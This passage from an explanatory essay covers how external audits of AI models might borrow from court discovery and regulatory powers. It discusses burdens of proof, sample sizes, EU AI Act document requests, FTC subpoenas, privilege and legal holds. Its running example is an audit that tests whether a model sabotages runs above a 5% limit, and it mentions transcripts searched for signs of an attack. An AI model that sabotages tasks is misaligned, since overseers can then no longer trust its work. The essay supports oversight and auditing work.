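Any count from 39 to 62 passes under one default and fails under the other.

A presumption of compliance also gives a developer a reason to share less evidence. Suppose the limit on sabotage is 5% of runs and the model's true rate is 8%. In 1,000 runs, the auditor would expect about 80 cases, easily enough to overturn the presumption. If the developer hands over only 50 typical runs, the auditor would expect about four. A model at the 5% limit would produce four or more cases in 50 runs about 24% of the time, so the auditor couldn't reject the presumption.

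If the auditor presumes that the model doesn't comply, the same 50 runs can't clear it even if all are clean, because a model at the limit would produce that result about 8% of the time. The developer would need at least 59 runs if all were clean, and many more if some showed sabotage. A developer with a safe model therefore gains by sharing more.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. City rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't say whether auditors should presume compliance. If auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. A fair tool may also be unable to meet the requirement, because a statistical test can't confirm the presumption, only give significant evidence against it.

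This approach requires an auditor to state the presumption, the limit and the tolerated risk of error before seeing the result. But the tolerated risk isn't a legal standard of proof, and confusing the two can cause serious mistakes. Suppose one model in 20 breaks the limit, and a test catches 80% of those models but wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag about 48. Each flag would be statistically significant, but only about 46% of them would be correct, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard.

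Cen and Alur also warn that errors accumulate over repeated audits. If an auditor checks a compliant model for 20 independent faults, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A test that only queries a model can't show what its developers intended, which often matters in US law. Courts can require emails and testimony to establish intent.

Cen and Alur let the default depend on context. A reasonable rule is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, if they can get the evidence. A developer that advertises its model as safe should have to prove that it is, since the developer controls the records. An auditor who accuses a developer of breaking a commitment should have to prove the accusation, unless the developer withholds the records that would settle the question.

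### The case against copying the courts

Court procedure is slow and expensive. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, whereas a party to a lawsuit normally gets 30 days to answer a single request for documents. Cost is a common objection to new court rules. Critics of Rule 707 feared that it would require costly experts, create an "uneven playing field" and give parties a way to cause delay, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. If audits followed court procedure, small nonprofit auditors would face the same imbalance against a developer's lawyers.

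Most audits are also voluntary. A developer that faces disclosure demands as broad as those in a lawsuit may decide not to invite auditors, and the public would lose the partial evidence it gets now. This is a serious argument for flexibility, though developers can use it against almost any request, and it weakens as laws begin to require audits.

Audits also have no judge, which is harder to make up for. Discovery works because a neutral judge can reject excessive requests, read disputed documents in private and punish refusals. Without one, detailed disclosure rules may only give the two sides more to argue about. A third party whom both sides choose can do the first two jobs but can't fine a side that refuses. A contract could partly solve this by requiring binding arbitration of disputes, or by forbidding the developer to advertise the audit while it refuses to supply records.

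Courts allow some concealment that would ruin an audit. A party can hire a consulting expert and, if the findings are unfavourable, not call that expert as a witness. Under Rule 26, the opponent can normally learn what the expert found only in exceptional circumstances. The rule also protects draft expert reports from disclosure. These rules make sense in litigation, where each side can hire its own experts, but an auditor who followed them could run ten tests and publish the results of only one.

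The parts of court procedure most worth borrowing don't need a judge. An auditor can ask the developer to state, whenever it refuses a request, whether it is withholding anything, and to correct its answers when it learns more. The auditor can also promise a reviewer access to the originals behind any summary. These steps would add at most a few hours to an audit.

### Regulators

Regulators have some of a court's powers, but they also conduct the investigation. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information, including records of a developer's safety tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission needs and set a deadline. It must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

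If those answers aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. An outside auditor could therefore examine a model at the developer's invitation or on the Commission's authority, and would have very different rights to the transcripts in each case.

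Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. It must also protect trade secrets. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. So a judge may eventually examine the case, but the Commission, as the investigator, makes the first decision about what is relevant.

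The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony while investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

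Auditors could copy the form of the EU's requests even without the EU's powers. A written request with a stated purpose, a precise description of what is wanted and a deadline is harder to ignore than a remark in a meeting. It also leaves a record if the developer refuses.

### When a lawsuit reaches the audit file

A promise of confidentiality doesn't exempt an auditor from a subpoena. Under Rule 45, a party to a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders, including an auditor. A judge may cancel or narrow a subpoena that seeks trade secrets, or one that seeks an expert's study when neither side hired the expert or requested the study. The exception for experts won't help much if the developer is a party to the lawsuit and commissioned the audit.

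In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege that would have let an accounting firm withhold from the tax authority its working papers on a company it audited. The Court reasoned partly that an auditor of public companies must be independent of its client and owes its ultimate loyalty to the company's investors and creditors. An AI auditor is unlikely to have a better claim to secrecy. The audit contract should therefore require the auditor to tell the developer about any subpoena, where the law allows, so that the developer has time to ask for a protective order.

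Developers may also try to make an audit privileged by having their lawyers commission it. US courts protect work product from disclosure, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers directed the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Mandiant already had a contract for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuit.

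An auditor should be wary of an arrangement like this even if it would hold up in court. If the developer's lawyers control the report, they could block publication or stop a second auditor from reading it. The contract should separate any private legal advice from the audit and state that the auditor owns the audit file.

A developer that shows privileged documents to an auditor also risks losing the protection for confidential legal advice, because an outsider has read it. The protection for work product, which is material prepared for litigation, is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up this protection by showing material to its independent auditor, because the auditor was neither a potential opponent nor likely to pass the material to one. A developer may reasonably hesitate to give the same material to an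 AI auditor who intends to publish, but it can often supply the transcripts and test results without the lawyers' comments.

Legal holds have the most immediate effect on an audit file. A legal hold is an instruction, prompted by a current or expected lawsuit or investigation, to stop deleting records. Jones Day's *Courts Are Closely Following Amended Rule 37(e)'s Limits on Sanctions* calls a proper hold the first step in reducing the risk of sanctions. In the sabotage test, the auditor planned to delete the original of run 640 because it contained real customers' addresses. If a relevant hold arrived first, the auditor would have to keep the original, preferably encrypted and offline, until the hold ended or a judge allowed the deletion. The hold would not by itself allow anyone else to read the file.

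The best-known order of this kind came in a copyright case that The New York Times and others had brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

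In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. Wang required the whole sample because conversations that didn't reproduce the plaintiffs' articles could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The plaintiffs thus avoided the problem METR had with its first 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack.

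OpenAI told customers that the preservation order didn't affect business users with a "zero data retention" agreement, because it wasn't storing their conversations. A promise to delete an auditor's test questions after 30 days gives weaker protection, since a court can suspend the deletion before it happens. An auditor who needs the questions to stay private should therefore ask for zero data retention, although whoever holds the only copy may be subpoenaed instead.
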